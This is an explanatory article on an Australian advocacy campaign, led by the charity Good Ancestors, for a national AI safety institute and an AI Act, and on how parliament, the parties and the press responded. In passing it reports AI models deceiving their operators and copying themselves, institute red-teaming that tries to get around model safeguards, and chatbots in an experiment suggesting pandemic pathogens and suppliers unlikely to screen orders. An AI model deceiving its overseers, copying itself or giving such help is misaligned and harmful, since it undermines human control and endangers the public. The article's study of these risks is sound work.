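# Australians for AI Safety's letters calling for an Australian AI Safety Institute

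## The 2023 letter and the first AI safety institutes

Australians for AI Safety is a campaign that organises joint letters from Australian researchers, technologists and members of the public to the federal government about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In 2024 and 2025, its signatories asked the government to create an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and advises ministers. In 2025 they also asked for an Australian AI Act that would place binding duties on those who build or deploy high-risk AI. The government announced the institute on 25 November 2025, and the UTS Human Technology Institute (2025), a university research centre in Sydney, welcomed it. However, the government dropped its plans for dedicated AI laws and chose to rely on existing ones, according to Information Age's *AI expert Toby Walsh slams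 govt for not regulating harms*.

The campaign began with a different list of requests in July 2023, when no country had an AI safety institute.

### The group and its organisers

Good Ancestors, a charity that lobbies for Australian policies against global catastrophic risks such as pandemics and AI, organises the campaign. Its chief executive, Greg Sadler, has spoken for the campaign since the first letter. In 2023 the charity, then called Good Ancestors Policy, described its role in modest terms. Its *Safe and Responsible AI* says that it "volunteered its support and expertise", while Sadler "acted as a spokesperson" and helped signatories reach the public. But *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*, a post published for the launch of the 2025 letter, credits Good Ancestors with leading the coordination and calls Sadler the group's coordinator. The accompanying press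 release, Australians for AI Safety's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025), also gives a Good Ancestors contact address.

In practice, the campaign is a Good Ancestors project with many outside signatories. Some of them have continued to support it, including Richard Dazeley, a professor of AI at Deakin University, who signed in 2023 and gave a statement of support in 2025. But professional advocates coordinate the demands, which the 2025 post describes as "calibrated to what can realistically be achieved".

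Good Ancestors says in a funding appeal that Sadler previously had a 15-year career in the Australian public service, with senior positions in catastrophic risk reduction, the COVID-19 response, cyber security and counter-terrorism, and a period as a senior political adviser. He also sits on the boards or advisory boards of several charities, including Effective Altruism Australia, part of a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and has long treated AI as a possible threat to human survival. Good Ancestors spends about 80 per cent of its effort on AI safety. It divides its work into an "outside game" of media, allied organisations and public letters, and an "inside game" of meetings with policy advisers and elected officials. It says officials in those meetings sometimes mention having heard similar ideas elsewhere, which it takes as a sign that its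 public work is effective.

According to the same appeal, the British AI safety institute funded the charity's research on novel AI risks, so a foreign institute has paid for some of the work of the people who campaigned for an Australian one. This is a reason to look for support for their arguments from people with no such tie, though it does not make the arguments wrong.

### The July 2023 letter

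The letter answered a government consultation. On 1 June 2023 the industry minister, Ed Husic, released a discussion paper on "safe and responsible AI" and a report led by Australia's chief scientist on generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text and images). *Responsible AI Australia have your say* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2023) invited views on what more the government could do, whether through voluntary tools and principles, enforceable laws and standards, or both. The department later extended the deadline from 26 July to 4 August.

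The consultation opened in the same week that leading AI scientists published a one-sentence warning that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Interview with David Koch, Sunrise, Seven Network*, Koch put the warning to the minister, Husic, and asked what AI could do. Husic responded with the example of Robodebt, in which an automated system had raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients. His answer took the risks of automated decisions seriously but did not address extinction. Soon afterwards, in *Interview with Kirsten Aiken, ABC's The Business*, he said he was trying to "not be an evangelist and not catastrophise".

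Australians for AI Safety published its letter on 21 July, the date on which Mulheron (2023) covered it for the radio programme *The Wire*. The signatories made four requests of Husic:

- recognise that AI could cause catastrophic and existential harm, existential here meaning a threat to the survival or long-term future of humanity;
- address uncertain but catastrophic risks alongside the known ones;
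- work with other countries on international governance;
- support research into AI safety.

The argument depends mostly on the second request. A government can legislate against biased lending decisions or AI-assisted scams after documenting them and counting the victims. But a policy that waits for evidence of harm will leave out catastrophes that have not happened yet, which could be the largest harms. The signatories proposed planning for both kinds of harm at once. Jenna Ong, a Canberra community organiser quoted in *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, Australians for AI Safety's media release for the letter, argued that common-sense precautions were worth taking "just in case", without claiming to know that AI was an existential risk.

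This reasoning is sensible when precautions are cheap. It is much less useful when they are expensive, because it gives a minister no way to decide how much to spend on a risk that nobody can measure. Most of the 2023 requests were cheap, including research funding and a place in international talks. Dazeley's proposal in the release, that regulation should require transparency from AI laboratories, would help with current harms as well as future ones. Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, used the same reasoning in a 2026 speech, when he spoke of "risks we cannot yet fully evidence" and argued that by the time the evidence was undeniable it might be too late to act.

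In July 2023 the campaign saw no sign of that view in government. Sadler complained that Husic continued to ignore the possibility of catastrophic or existential harm and had dismissed such warnings as "darkly negative". Those two words are weak evidence of what Husic meant, because the release gives no date, occasion or surrounding sentence for them, and Mulheron took them from the campaign's spokesperson. In his longer answers from the period, Husic changed the subject more than he denied the risk. He spoke of public worry that the technology was "getting ahead of itself", then turned to disinformation, automated decisions and the benefits for medicine. The campaign's criticism of the discussion paper was better supported. Bridget Loughhead, who had attended a forum on AI in Melbourne, called it disappointing that the government could publish 42 pages on AI "without mentioning the main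 thing people are talking about".

### Whether the 2023 letter asked for a new body

Yanni Kyriacos, who signed the letter and later became director of AI Safety Australia & New Zealand, gave a different account of its contents. In an email to politicians that Kyriacos posted online, Kyriacos wrote that Australians for AI Safety had called for the government "to set up an AI Commission (or similar body)". If that were a fair summary of the 2023 letter, the demand for an institute would date from the campaign's launch.

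None of the letter's four requests is for a commission, an institute or any other new body. The media release does not call for one either. It summarises the letter as a plea for global agreements that take account of longer-term risks and for more safety research in Australian universities. It also describes the AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore had just set up to develop testing tools, and the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which runs technical tests on algorithms. It adds that Australia "is yet to propose a national lab of this kind", but does not ask the minister to set one up. The letter may have mentioned a commission as an example, but the campaign did not present one as a demand.

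The email itself may also be unreliable. Kyriacos wrote it after the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 and urged the government to honour a commitment made there to create a "national or regional AI safety body", but the declaration Australia signed at the summit created no such obligation. Kyriacos may have been thinking of the separate submissions that Good Ancestors made in its own name, since the email mentions working with the charity on one of them.

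Those submissions did ask for a new body. The charity's response to the 2023 federal consultation called for "an Australian AI lab to assess and build safe AI models", research funding and more AI expertise in government. Good Ancestors Policy's *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), a submission to a state parliamentary inquiry, asked the state to work with other governments on "a national laboratory for AI safety, modelled on international best practice", and to use it to check and monitor the AI systems in use in New South Wales. The inquiry received the submission on 18 October, two weeks before the Bletchley summit.

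When the government announced its institute, Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) described the decision as a response to calls from "Australia's AI safety community dating back to 2023". That dating is accurate on a close reading, because the community had made such calls by then through Good Ancestors, although the open letter to Husic was not one of them.

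### What an AI safety institute does

The New South Wales paper also shows why the charity thought a laboratory was necessary. Governments usually grade AI by its use, so they rate a system that screens job applicants as riskier than one that recommends films. A general-purpose chatbot has no single use to grade. Good Ancestors argued for a "second axis", the danger of the system itself whatever its intended use. Its leading example was an experiment in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots suggested four pathogens that could cause a pandemic, explained how to make them from synthetic DNA and named suppliers unlikely to screen orders. No comparison group used an ordinary search engine, so the experiment showed what the chatbots would disclose but not how much they added. Finding that out takes trained staff and access to the models, and governments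 set up AI safety institutes to do this work.

Testers at an AI safety institute try to find out how much harm a model could do. They give it tasks that could help someone cause harm, such as finding flaws in software or planning work with a pathogen, and try to get around its safeguards, a practice called red-teaming. They also look for behaviour that would make a model hard to control. Sadler's *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?* says the British institute studies whether models can deceive their operators or copy themselves without help. It adds that Britain has since renamed the institute the AI Security Institute, with little change to its priorities. The staff report their findings to the developer and to government, and publish some of them.

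A regulator applies the law to companies and can investigate them, order them to change a product or seek penalties. An institute normally has no such powers and often depends on developers for access to models before release. Mondaq's *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* describes the British institute as a "government-backed research body" and says the Australian one is expected to work alongside existing regulators.

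The government's announcement, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Ayres and Charlton, 2025), promised a body that would evaluate new AI capabilities, share information, publish research and advise where laws might need updating, which is ordinary work for an institute. It also promised the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law", which sounds like enforcement. But it included no new legal powers, and Charlton spoke of the institute "working directly with regulators". Such an institute can find that a model is dangerous and report it, but another body must have the power to act on the finding, which is why the campaign came to ask for a law as well.

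### From Bletchley to Seoul

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The British and American governments announced the world's first two AI safety institutes that week. Australia sent Husic and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles. Husic signed the Bletchley Declaration for Australia, and its signatories accepted that AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The government had therefore formally met the first of the campaign's July requests within four months.

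Husic's emphasis had hardly changed. In *Press conference, AI Safety Summit, London* (Marles and Husic, 2023), a journalist asked what the risks to Australia were. Marles said it was "obviously important" to consider existential risk early, then turned to privacy and phishing. Husic acknowledged that Australians had asked in the consultation for a "circuit breaker" or a "handbrake", then talked about biased data and jobs. Later in the session, he said he was worried about AI-generated disinformation and "not worried about robots taking over".

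The two ministers welcomed the British and American institutes and looked forward to working with them, but did not propose an Australian one. When asked in *Interview with Sabra Lane, ABC AM* why Australia was taking so long to act, Husic pointed to the Responsible AI Network, which the national science agency CSIRO had set up to bring industry, academics and governments together. The network was for sharing good practice, not for testing AI. He also saw a case for testing, and said in the same radio interview that companies could not "mark their own homework" and that the government would examine safety testing of AI locally. In June he had already asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to let Australian scientists study the company's models before release, and by Husic's account Altman agreed. The new institutes were about to seek similar early access for themselves, with permanent staff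 to make use of it.

Other countries soon followed. Japan opened an institute in February 2024. Canada announced funding for one in April and opened it in November. Singapore gave the role to an existing university research centre in May, and South Korea opened its institute in November. Australians for AI Safety took up the cause in August 2024. Its *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute* (2024) listed six countries that had "moved to create" institutes, wording that allowed for Canada and South Korea, whose institutes had not yet opened.

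By then Australia had attended a second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, with 27 other countries and the European Union. It agreed to three documents there, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024): the Seoul Declaration, a statement of intent on cooperation in AI safety science, and a broader ministerial statement. Ten countries and the EU signed the Declaration, and its passage on safety institutes later became the campaign's main evidence. Several governments also announced that they would work together through an international network of safety institutes, which Australia said it would join. Because Australia had no institute, the department undertook to coordinate the country's part in the network.

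## What the 2024 and 2025 letters asked for, and who signed

Australians for AI Safety had probably called for an AI safety institute before Australia agreed to anything in Seoul. In March 2024, the Senate set up a Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence to examine the opportunities and effects of AI in Australia. The campaign's first letter to ask for an institute was a joint submission to this committee from more than 40 Australian AI experts.

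### The 2024 submission

The experts most likely wrote their joint submission before the Seoul summit, in which case their request did not depend on the Seoul Declaration. The committee took written submissions until 10 May, eleven days before the summit opened, according to the International Publishers Association's *Australian Senate Committee Recommends Action on AI*. The joint submission may have been late, as at least one research centre's was, but *ADM+S Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence* (Weatherall, Angus and colleagues, 2024) is dated 17 May, which was still before the summit. The passages the campaign later quoted from the joint submission also mention "growing global efforts" on AI safety, not a promise by Australia.

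They gave two reasons in the extracts that Australians for AI Safety published in August. First, other countries were already working on the safety of systems that might match or exceed human abilities, and Australia had "yet to position itself to learn from and contribute to" that work. Second, they wrote, "Too often, lessons are learned only after something goes wrong", and they argued that it was too risky for the country to learn that way with systems this capable.

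The second reason repeats the 2023 letter's case for acting before the evidence is complete. The institute strengthens that case because it would employ people to measure the risks.

Good Ancestors, a charity, also sent the committee its own, more detailed submission, *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI* (2024). It proposed that the institute evaluate advanced AI systems, drive research into the safety of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and work with similar bodies overseas. It also proposed safety screening for synthetic DNA, a request the campaign took up again two years later.

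### The Senate hearing of August 2024

In evidence to senators on 16 August, Sadler praised Australia's existing National AI Centre but said its job was to encourage adoption, which left it with a "competing requirement" when it came to safety. He wanted an institute "on the UK model", set up specifically to think about the risks of next-generation models. The independent senator David Pocock reproduced the passage in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (2024). It is a good argument for separating the two jobs, since an agency that exists to get businesses using AI has little incentive to publicise the technology's faults.

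Soroush Pour, the chief executive of the start-up Harmony Intelligence, also testified. He warned that the next generation of models could pose "grave risks to public safety" and said that Australian researchers and businesses had world-leading skills but far too little government support. He argued that an institute would help to create "a powerful new export industry". Pour's company tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, so he knew the subject well, but he also had a commercial interest because an institute would probably increase demand for such testing.

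The campaign received unexpected support from Lee Hickin, Microsoft's AI technology and policy lead for Asia, who told the committee that Australian business would benefit if the country took part in the international network of institutes. The endorsement is useful because Hickin had no role in the campaign. However, an institute without legal powers would place very little burden on a company like Microsoft, which might respond differently to a law. After hearing what Britain and Canada spent on their institutes, Pocock said an Australian one seemed "very doable".

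### The 2025 election letter

On 24 March 2025, with a federal election approaching, the campaign launched an open letter to the next government. The letter repeated the request for an institute and added one for an Australian AI Act.

Australians for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a press release from the last week of the election campaign, defines both the institute and the Act. The institute would be a "well-funded, independent body" that does the usual testing, research and advising. The Act would place "mandatory guardrails and clear liability" on those who develop or deploy high-risk and general-purpose AI. Mandatory guardrails are legally binding duties. Husic had consulted on them in 2024 but had not introduced a bill.

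The words "general-purpose" would extend the Act to the models themselves as well as their uses. This would close the gap that Good Ancestors pointed out to the New South Wales inquiry in 2023. The Act would also provide the legal powers that an institute lacks.

Anyone could sign, although the organisers particularly wanted experts, public figures and people with a connection to Australia. By 7 April the letter had more than 200 endorsements from "experts, public figures, and concerned citizens", according to Australians for AI Safety's *The $600 Billion Question* (2025). By 14 May the campaign reported "hundreds". It did not say in either release how many were experts, so the totals do not measure how much expert support had grown since 2024, when about 40 people signed and the campaign described them all as experts.

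The best-known supporter is Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher at Oxford University who wrote *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival. Pour and Kyriacos also signed, as did Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. All four already worked on AI risk or other existential risks, so their support was predictable. Richard Dazeley, the Deakin professor who had signed in 2023, brought technical expertise in machine learning.

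Two other academics who supported the letter work further from AI safety. Paul Salmon, who studies human factors (how people and technical systems interact and how accidents result), called both the institute and the Act "urgently required". Terry Flew, a professor at the University of Sydney, was concerned with public trust. Their support is stronger evidence that the demands appealed to people outside the AI safety community.

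The campaign also publicised statements from business founders and members of the public. Michael Kerrison, a former consultant, said that shortly after his child was born he saw advanced models show deceptive abilities, and that he then left his job to work on AI governance. Jisoo Kim, co-founder of Clear AI, argued that businesses wanted clear rules. Kim joined an online town hall on 9 April with Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor and the lead author of the ADM+S submission. The organisers said the panel would include views that did not align with the letter, so appearing on it was not an endorsement of the letter.

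After the election, the campaign sent the letter to the two new ministers responsible for AI. Tim Ayres received it on 14 May, his first day as industry minister, and Andrew Charlton, the new assistant minister for technology, received a copy. Australians for AI Safety's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025) asked both men to "pick up the pace" on the institute and the Act, and said Husic had been slow on both. This made it easy for them to agree, because they could blame the delay on their predecessor.

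### The promise made at Seoul

The simplest argument for the institute was that Australia had already promised one. At Seoul, Australia and other governments had committed to "create or expand AI safety institutes". The campaign said every other signatory had done so by March 2025.

A minister could accept this argument without a view on whether AI might cause a catastrophe. Sadler called it a "dangerous precedent" for Australia to commit formally to specific actions and then not follow through. He added a strategic reason in *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025), an article for The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site. He argued that international norms were weakening and that this was a bad time to break a commitment to partners such as Britain, South Korea and the European Union.

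The argument depends on what Australia agreed to, and the campaign described that commitment more firmly over time. In August 2024 it quoted the phrase about creating or expanding institutes. On 7 April 2025 it also traced the pledge to the Bletchley Declaration, which contained no such commitment. By 14 May it was telling the new ministers that Husic had "promised" in Seoul that Australia would create an institute.

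### Trust as a condition of adoption

The argument about trust was more ambitious, because it presented safety as a way to achieve the government's own economic goals. Its steps are as follows:

1. Australia will gain much of the economic benefit of AI only if people and businesses use it.
2. People are reluctant to use technology they do not trust, and many Australians do not trust AI.
3. They have good reasons, since frontier systems are hard to predict and their workings are not transparent.
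4. Independent testing and binding legal duties would remove some of those reasons.
5. The government should therefore introduce both if it wants faster adoption.

Sadler had made a short version of this argument in August 2024, when he said the government would fail in its economic ambitions for AI unless it could satisfy Australians that it was working to make AI safe. The argument became the campaign's main theme in 2025. Flew provided the second step: "If people do not trust AI, they will be reluctant to use it."

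The third step in the argument is that if people are wary of AI because nobody independent has checked the systems, the checking has to come before trust, and government advertising can't replace it. In Kyriacos's words, "Robust assurance justifies trust", where assurance means testing a system and showing that it is safe. Australians for AI Safety also pointed out that the government's own AI Ethics Principles call for transparency, explainability, reliability and safety, and said an institute could lead the technical work needed to meet them.

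The letter's main example was aviation. Flying is inherently dangerous, but millions of people treat it as routine, and the campaign argued that strict safety regulation allowed the industry to flourish. Kim made a similar comparison with cars. People who buy a new car assume it has passed its safety checks, and do not expect to crash-test it or be liable if the brakes fail. Kim wanted the same for businesses that buy AI systems.

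Both comparisons are stronger arguments for the Act than for the institute. Passengers rely on authorities that can ground an unsafe aircraft, and drivers rely on standards that manufacturers must meet. An institute could develop tests, but it could not make a company pass them before selling its product. If the government accepted only the first demand, for an institute, it could not provide all the protection described in the aviation argument.

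### A say over systems built abroad

Companies in other countries build most of the AI systems that Australians will use. In a statement of support, Ord warned that without an institute, Australia might have "little say on the AI systems that will increasingly affect its future", but that with one it could take part in international decisions about the technology. Delaney likewise argued that middle powers such as Australia had an important role in strengthening safety measures.

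In the *Strategist* article, Sadler argued that the United States was deregulating its technology industry and racing China to build artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could rival human thinking. He thought this made American laboratories less likely to deal with dangers at their source, including cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over advanced systems. Australia could rely on other countries to assess these dangers, but Sadler warned that governments had used such dependence as leverage in other areas of security. He added that China had created its own institute and signalled that it was willing to work with the Western ones.

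This is a convincing case for having Australian experts who can assess a foreign model and tell ministers what it can do. It is less convincing as a case that they would give Australia influence, because they would give the country something to contribute to international talks but no power over an American company.

In the same article, Sadler wrote that an AI Act had "policy merit" but might face "a rocky political path". In March 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, had complained to President Trump about Australia's proposed regulation of high-risk AI and urged him to bring another Australian technology policy, the News Media Bargaining Code, into a trade dispute. An institute carried no such risk, and Sadler recommended it as something the government could do immediately. The advice was tactically sensible, but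 it also gave a cautious government a reason to create the institute and leave the Act for later.

### The economic case

Good Ancestors made the financial case for an institute in its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025), sent to the Treasury in January 2025, two months before the letter. It proposed spending between $8 million and $50 million a year, and compared this with estimates that AI adoption could be worth between $45 billion and $600 billion a year to Australia by 2030. On those figures, the institute would cost between 0.001 and 0.1 per cent of the benefit.

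Australia would receive much of that benefit without an institute, so the comparison should count only what the institute would add. Even on the smallest estimate of the benefit and the largest estimate of the cost, the institute would pay for itself if it raised the value of AI adoption by about a tenth of one per cent. That is a better argument than the $600 billion figure, which the campaign used to advertise its town hall and which comes from the top of a very wide range.

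To show that an institute could have such an effect, the charity cited an estimate from the Tech Council of Australia, an industry association, that fast adoption of AI would be worth 156 per cent more each year by 2030 than slow adoption, or about 2.6 times as much. Good Ancestors' *Australian AI Policy White Paper* (2025), which accompanied the letter to Ayres, described this as a "2.6x opportunity from higher trust". But the estimate compared speeds of adoption, which also depend on cost, skills and how useful the products are, so trust could account for only part of the gap, and an institute for only part of the change in trust.

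The submission also developed Pour's argument about exports. Companies around the world will need someone to test and certify their AI systems, and the charity reasoned that Australian firms could sell this service abroad by building on the country's expertise in mining safety, aviation standards and food biosecurity. It forecast that the global market would reach $276 billion by 2030. Five months earlier the campaign had said only that the market "could be worth" that amount in US dollars. The charity did not estimate how much of the market Australian firms could win. An institute might help by training specialists and being an early customer for local firms, but the export argument is the most speculative part of the case.

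The royal commission into Robodebt had recommended better oversight of automated systems, and the charity Good Ancestors argued that this required technical staff inside government. This argument for an institute was based on a failure Husic had already acknowledged rather than on a forecast.

### How the requests changed from 2023 to 2026

On 4 May 2026, after the government had announced the institute and decided against an AI Act, the campaign made a narrower request. It asked the agriculture minister, Julie Collins, to require that imported synthetic DNA come from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. The signatories stressed that Collins's department could do this under existing law. They also quoted the government's National AI Plan, which made each regulator responsible for AI harms in its own field.

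More than 125 people signed, and the federal industry department released their names under freedom of information law (DISR, 2026). The signatories include biosecurity researchers, doctors, the federal MP Kate Chaney and an employee of the AI company Anthropic, along with Ord, Pour and three Good Ancestors staff. About a quarter gave no job or institution.

| Letter | Addressee | Demand | Main argument | Signatories |
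|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Ed Husic, industry minister | Recognise catastrophic risks and plan for them; work with other countries; fund safety research | Governments should prepare for uncertain catastrophes as well as known harms | AI experts and organisations |
| 2024 submission | Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence | An AI safety institute | Australia should join global safety work before something goes wrong | More than 40 AI experts |
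| 2025 election letter | The next government, then Tim Ayres and Andrew Charlton | An AI safety institute and an AI Act | Australians will not adopt AI they do not trust, and Australia promised an institute at Seoul | "Hundreds" of experts, public figures and members of the public |
| May 2026 | Julie Collins, agriculture minister | Screening of imported synthetic DNA | AI makes biological weapons easier to develop, and existing powers can reduce the risk | More than 125 AI and biosecurity experts and members of the public |

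The demands became easier to check, because people can verify whether a government has an institute, whereas Husic could have claimed to recognise catastrophic risk simply by signing a declaration. In 2023 the campaign's main argument was that the minister should take possible catastrophe seriously, but in 2025 it was that safety would help ministers raise productivity.

The organisers still worried about catastrophe. In their white paper, they warned of AI-assisted bioweapons and proposed a future global treaty that could cap AI capabilities to stop anyone building a system that dramatically exceeds human abilities. For the current term of government, they recommended more modest steps, such as recruiting Australian AI experts from overseas, strengthening the voluntary safety standard for companies and bidding to host an international AI summit. The 2025 letter made only the two demands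 that the campaign thought a government could accept.

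## How parties, ministers and the press responded

In November 2024 the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence gave the first official answer to the campaign's request for an AI safety institute. None of the 13 recommendations in its *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) is for an institute. The first is for an AI Act to regulate high-risk uses across the whole economy, and the third would explicitly count general-purpose models as high-risk.

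### The Senate committee's report

*Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, the chapter on regulation in the senators' report, published by the Parliament of Australia, reports that several participants wanted "a body tasked with oversight of AI", such as a safety institute. Its footnotes cite Sadler's evidence, the campaign's submission, and submissions from the technology company Infosys and several research groups. The senators accepted that frontier models might severely threaten public safety, and cited Good Ancestors on what Australia had agreed to at Bletchley.

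However, they wanted to deal with these dangers through legislation. They argued that amending existing laws one at a time would leave gaps, and that companies rich enough to build general-purpose models could afford to comply with rules on testing and transparency. The committee therefore backed an AI Act rather than the institute, which had been the main demand in the campaign's submission.

In his additional comments, independent senator David Pocock recommended that the government "fund a national AI safety centre in the next federal budget" and introduce mandatory guardrails in the next sitting period. He wrote that the committee had heard strong evidence for a safety centre, and quoted only one witness, Sadler, in support.

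David Shoebridge, the committee's deputy chair, wrote separately for the Australian Greens. He was disappointed that his colleagues had not proposed an overarching national strategy, and thought their focus on high-risk AI neglected more ordinary uses. His recommendations covered a strategy, creative workers' contracts, automated decisions and the environmental effects of data centres. He did not recommend an institute, although his party supported one five months later.

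The two members from the Coalition, the conservative opposition, dissented. In *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds said they did not necessarily oppose an AI Act but would accept one only as a "last resort", to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws could not. They argued that an Act would inevitably reduce private sector productivity when it was barely growing, and cited finance and technology industry groups that preferred existing rules. They also called the government's inaction on AI "a disgrace" and warned of threats to privacy, copyright and national security. They made no alternative recommendations, as the Australian Government (2026) later pointed out, and so did not propose an institute.

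Neither major party had a position on the institute when the committee finished. The parties were more clearly divided on an AI Act, because Labor's senators had supported one in the main report. But a committee's recommendations do not bind the government, and Labor ministers had not yet decided what to do.

### The scorecard and the town hall

Australians for AI Safety launched a scorecard with its 2025 letter to try to make the parties decide where they stood on the institute and the AI Act. The scorecard compared the positions of parties and candidates. Voters could look up the candidates in their electorate, read the major parties' replies alongside experts' evaluations, and use the website to email any candidate who had not stated a position.

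The organisers hoped to benefit from a close result. *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign* cited forecasts of about a 40 per cent chance of a hung parliament, in which neither major party could govern alone. Minor parties and independents could then ask for an institute or an AI Act in return for their support, so the organisers had reason to secure their commitments before the vote.

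On 30 April, three days before the election, Australians for AI Safety published the results. Four parties fully backed both policies: the Greens, the Animal Justice Party, the Indigenous-Aboriginal Party of Australia and Trumpet of Patriots. Pocock and other independents also endorsed them. The Libertarian Party generally opposed both policies as "government schemes". The campaign's graphic showed question marks beside Labor and the Coalition.

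The four supporting parties agree on little else. The Greens are on the left, while Trumpet of Patriots is a right-wing populist party financed by the mining businessman Clive Palmer. This suggests the demands were not confined to one side of politics. However, of the four, only the Greens had seats in the federal parliament, and a small party can easily endorse a policy that it does not expect to fund or defend against industry.

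In its reply, the Coalition repeated the complaint its senators had made in November. It said Labor had "completely failed to take decisive action" and criticised the government for holding roundtables and commissioning reports, but did not say whether a Coalition government would create an institute or pass an Act. Taylor Hawkins of Foundations for Tomorrow, which supported the campaign's call, described this as "policrastination", with one party accusing the other of inaction while proposing no action of its own.

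Labor was also vague. When Human Rights Watch's *Australia 2025 Election Questionnaire* (2025) asked how the party would protect personal data in forthcoming AI regulations, Labor promised to make Australia "a leader in the safe and responsible adoption of AI technologies" and pointed to its work on privacy law. The scorecard could not show whether a vague party was undecided or avoiding the question. Within eight months Labor had adopted one of the two policies and moved away from the other.

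The campaign also held an online town hall on 9 April, where voters could question candidates and experts. Shoebridge accepted an invitation for the Greens, and the organisers also invited Husic for Labor and Sussan Ley for the Liberals. Australians for AI Safety said the panel would discuss the risks of AI, the economic effects of public trust and why businesses wanted an AI Act. Besides Weatherall and Kim, the panel included Liam Carroll, a safety researcher at the Gradient Institute, and Jess Graham, who had studied Australians' priorities for AI at the University of Queensland. The town hall had not produced a commitment from either major party when the campaign published its results three weeks later.

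Labor won a large majority on 3 May, so the minor parties and independents who had endorsed the policies had no chance to bargain for them in a hung parliament.

### Press coverage

The 2025 letter and the scorecard appear to have received little national coverage. Most of the material that circulated was the campaign's own writing. Kalkine Media, a financial news site, ran the Australians for AI Safety launch release word for word, and the *Journal of Cyber Policy* reprinted several releases through a distribution service that accepts no responsibility for their accuracy. These copies made the campaign easier to find online, but they are not evidence that a journalist examined its claims or thought them newsworthy.

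The 2024 submission had received similar treatment. *AI experts urge creation of National AI Safety Institute*, an article in the trade publication Australian Manufacturing, credits the campaign's news release and takes its polling and quotations from it. The article also strengthens one claim, saying Microsoft had "warned" that Australia was at risk of falling behind, where the release said "suggested".

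The most prominent article about the 2025 letter was an opinion piece by Sadler in *The Strategist*. He described the letter from the outside, writing that "Australia's AI experts united in a call for action". When the website Open Forum republished the piece, its author note identified Sadler as chief executive of Good Ancestors but did not mention that he coordinated the campaign. A reader could easily have mistaken the article for an independent endorsement.

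The government's announcement in November attracted more independent reporting. InnovationAus, a technology policy news site, had the story before the ministers' press conference. *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards* (2025), from the national news agency AAP, made the institute sound like a regulator by describing it as a "national watchdog" that would ensure businesses did not break the rules.

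Information Age (2025), the Australian Computer Society's magazine, gave the fullest account, with responses from the opposition, unions and researchers. Even its expert comment came partly from the campaign. Its quotes from Sadler and two University of Queensland researchers, Michael Noetel and Alexander Saeri, also appear in the release that Australians for AI Safety issued that day. Noetel called the institute "an excellent move" but wanted a leader with credibility in Silicon Valley, while Saeri asked for a clear focus on frontier risks. The campaign was therefore much better at shaping reports of the decision than at getting its letter into the news beforehand.

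### The announcement of November 2025

Ayres and Charlton announced the Australian AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025. It would be part of Ayres's department and begin work in early 2026. In their written statement, they presented it mainly as a way to gain the economic benefits of AI safely. Ayres wanted Australians to be "confident to use this game-changing technology" and spoke of protecting them from "malign uses". This was close to the campaign's argument that safety would encourage adoption, though the ministers did not mention catastrophe or loss of control.

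At the press conference, Ayres and Charlton gave a second reason for funding the institute. Ayres described it as a commitment Australia had "signed up to" in Seoul (Ayres, 2025, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*), and Charlton said the government was now delivering on it. The campaign had made the same argument since August 2024.

Charlton also said he preferred an institute to fixed rules because AI was changing so quickly that any rules made now would be out of date within six to twelve months, whereas an institute could keep learning. This is a good reason to keep detailed technical requirements out of an Act, but a poor reason to have no Act at all, because a general duty to test a product and disclose its risks would still apply when new models appeared. The Senate committee had already considered the problem and recommended defining high-risk AI by principles, with a non-exhaustive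 list of examples.

The opposition did not object to the institute. Alex Hawke, the shadow industry minister, told Information Age that the Coalition wanted Australians protected from AI risks, but the announcement did "not make up for Labor's dithering". He accused the government of sending mixed messages because Husic, who lost his ministry after the election, still publicly supported an AI Act. Hawke also warned that AI must not become a "trojan horse" for unions to interfere in workplaces.

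The ACTU, the national union federation, welcomed the institute in *Unions welcome new AI Safety Institute* (2025), which said AI developers had taken workers' content, disrupted their jobs and breached their rights. ACTU assistant secretary Joseph Mitchell valued the institute because he expected it to help hold developers to Australian law. This purpose differs from the one Saeri described, and an institute with limited staff might have to choose between them.

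Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, had earlier said Australia "desperately" needed such a body. He responded to the news with "Bravo!"

### The turn away from an AI Act

A week later, on 2 December, the government released its National AI Plan. The University of Sydney's *Australia's national AI plan released* (2025) summarised its aim as accelerating the spread and development of AI while the new institute monitored the technology. The plan relied on existing laws to deal with harm. When the institute was announced, Information Age had reported that the government had received advice to pause work on mandatory guardrails and had dropped its plans for a dedicated Act.

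This was a considerable change of position. In January 2024 the government had said that existing laws did not adequately prevent harms from AI. In September it called the regulatory system "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI, and consulted on ten guardrails and three ways to make them binding: adapting existing laws, amending them through framework legislation, or creating a new AI Act. The Senate committee rejected adapting existing laws as too fragmented and chose a new Act.

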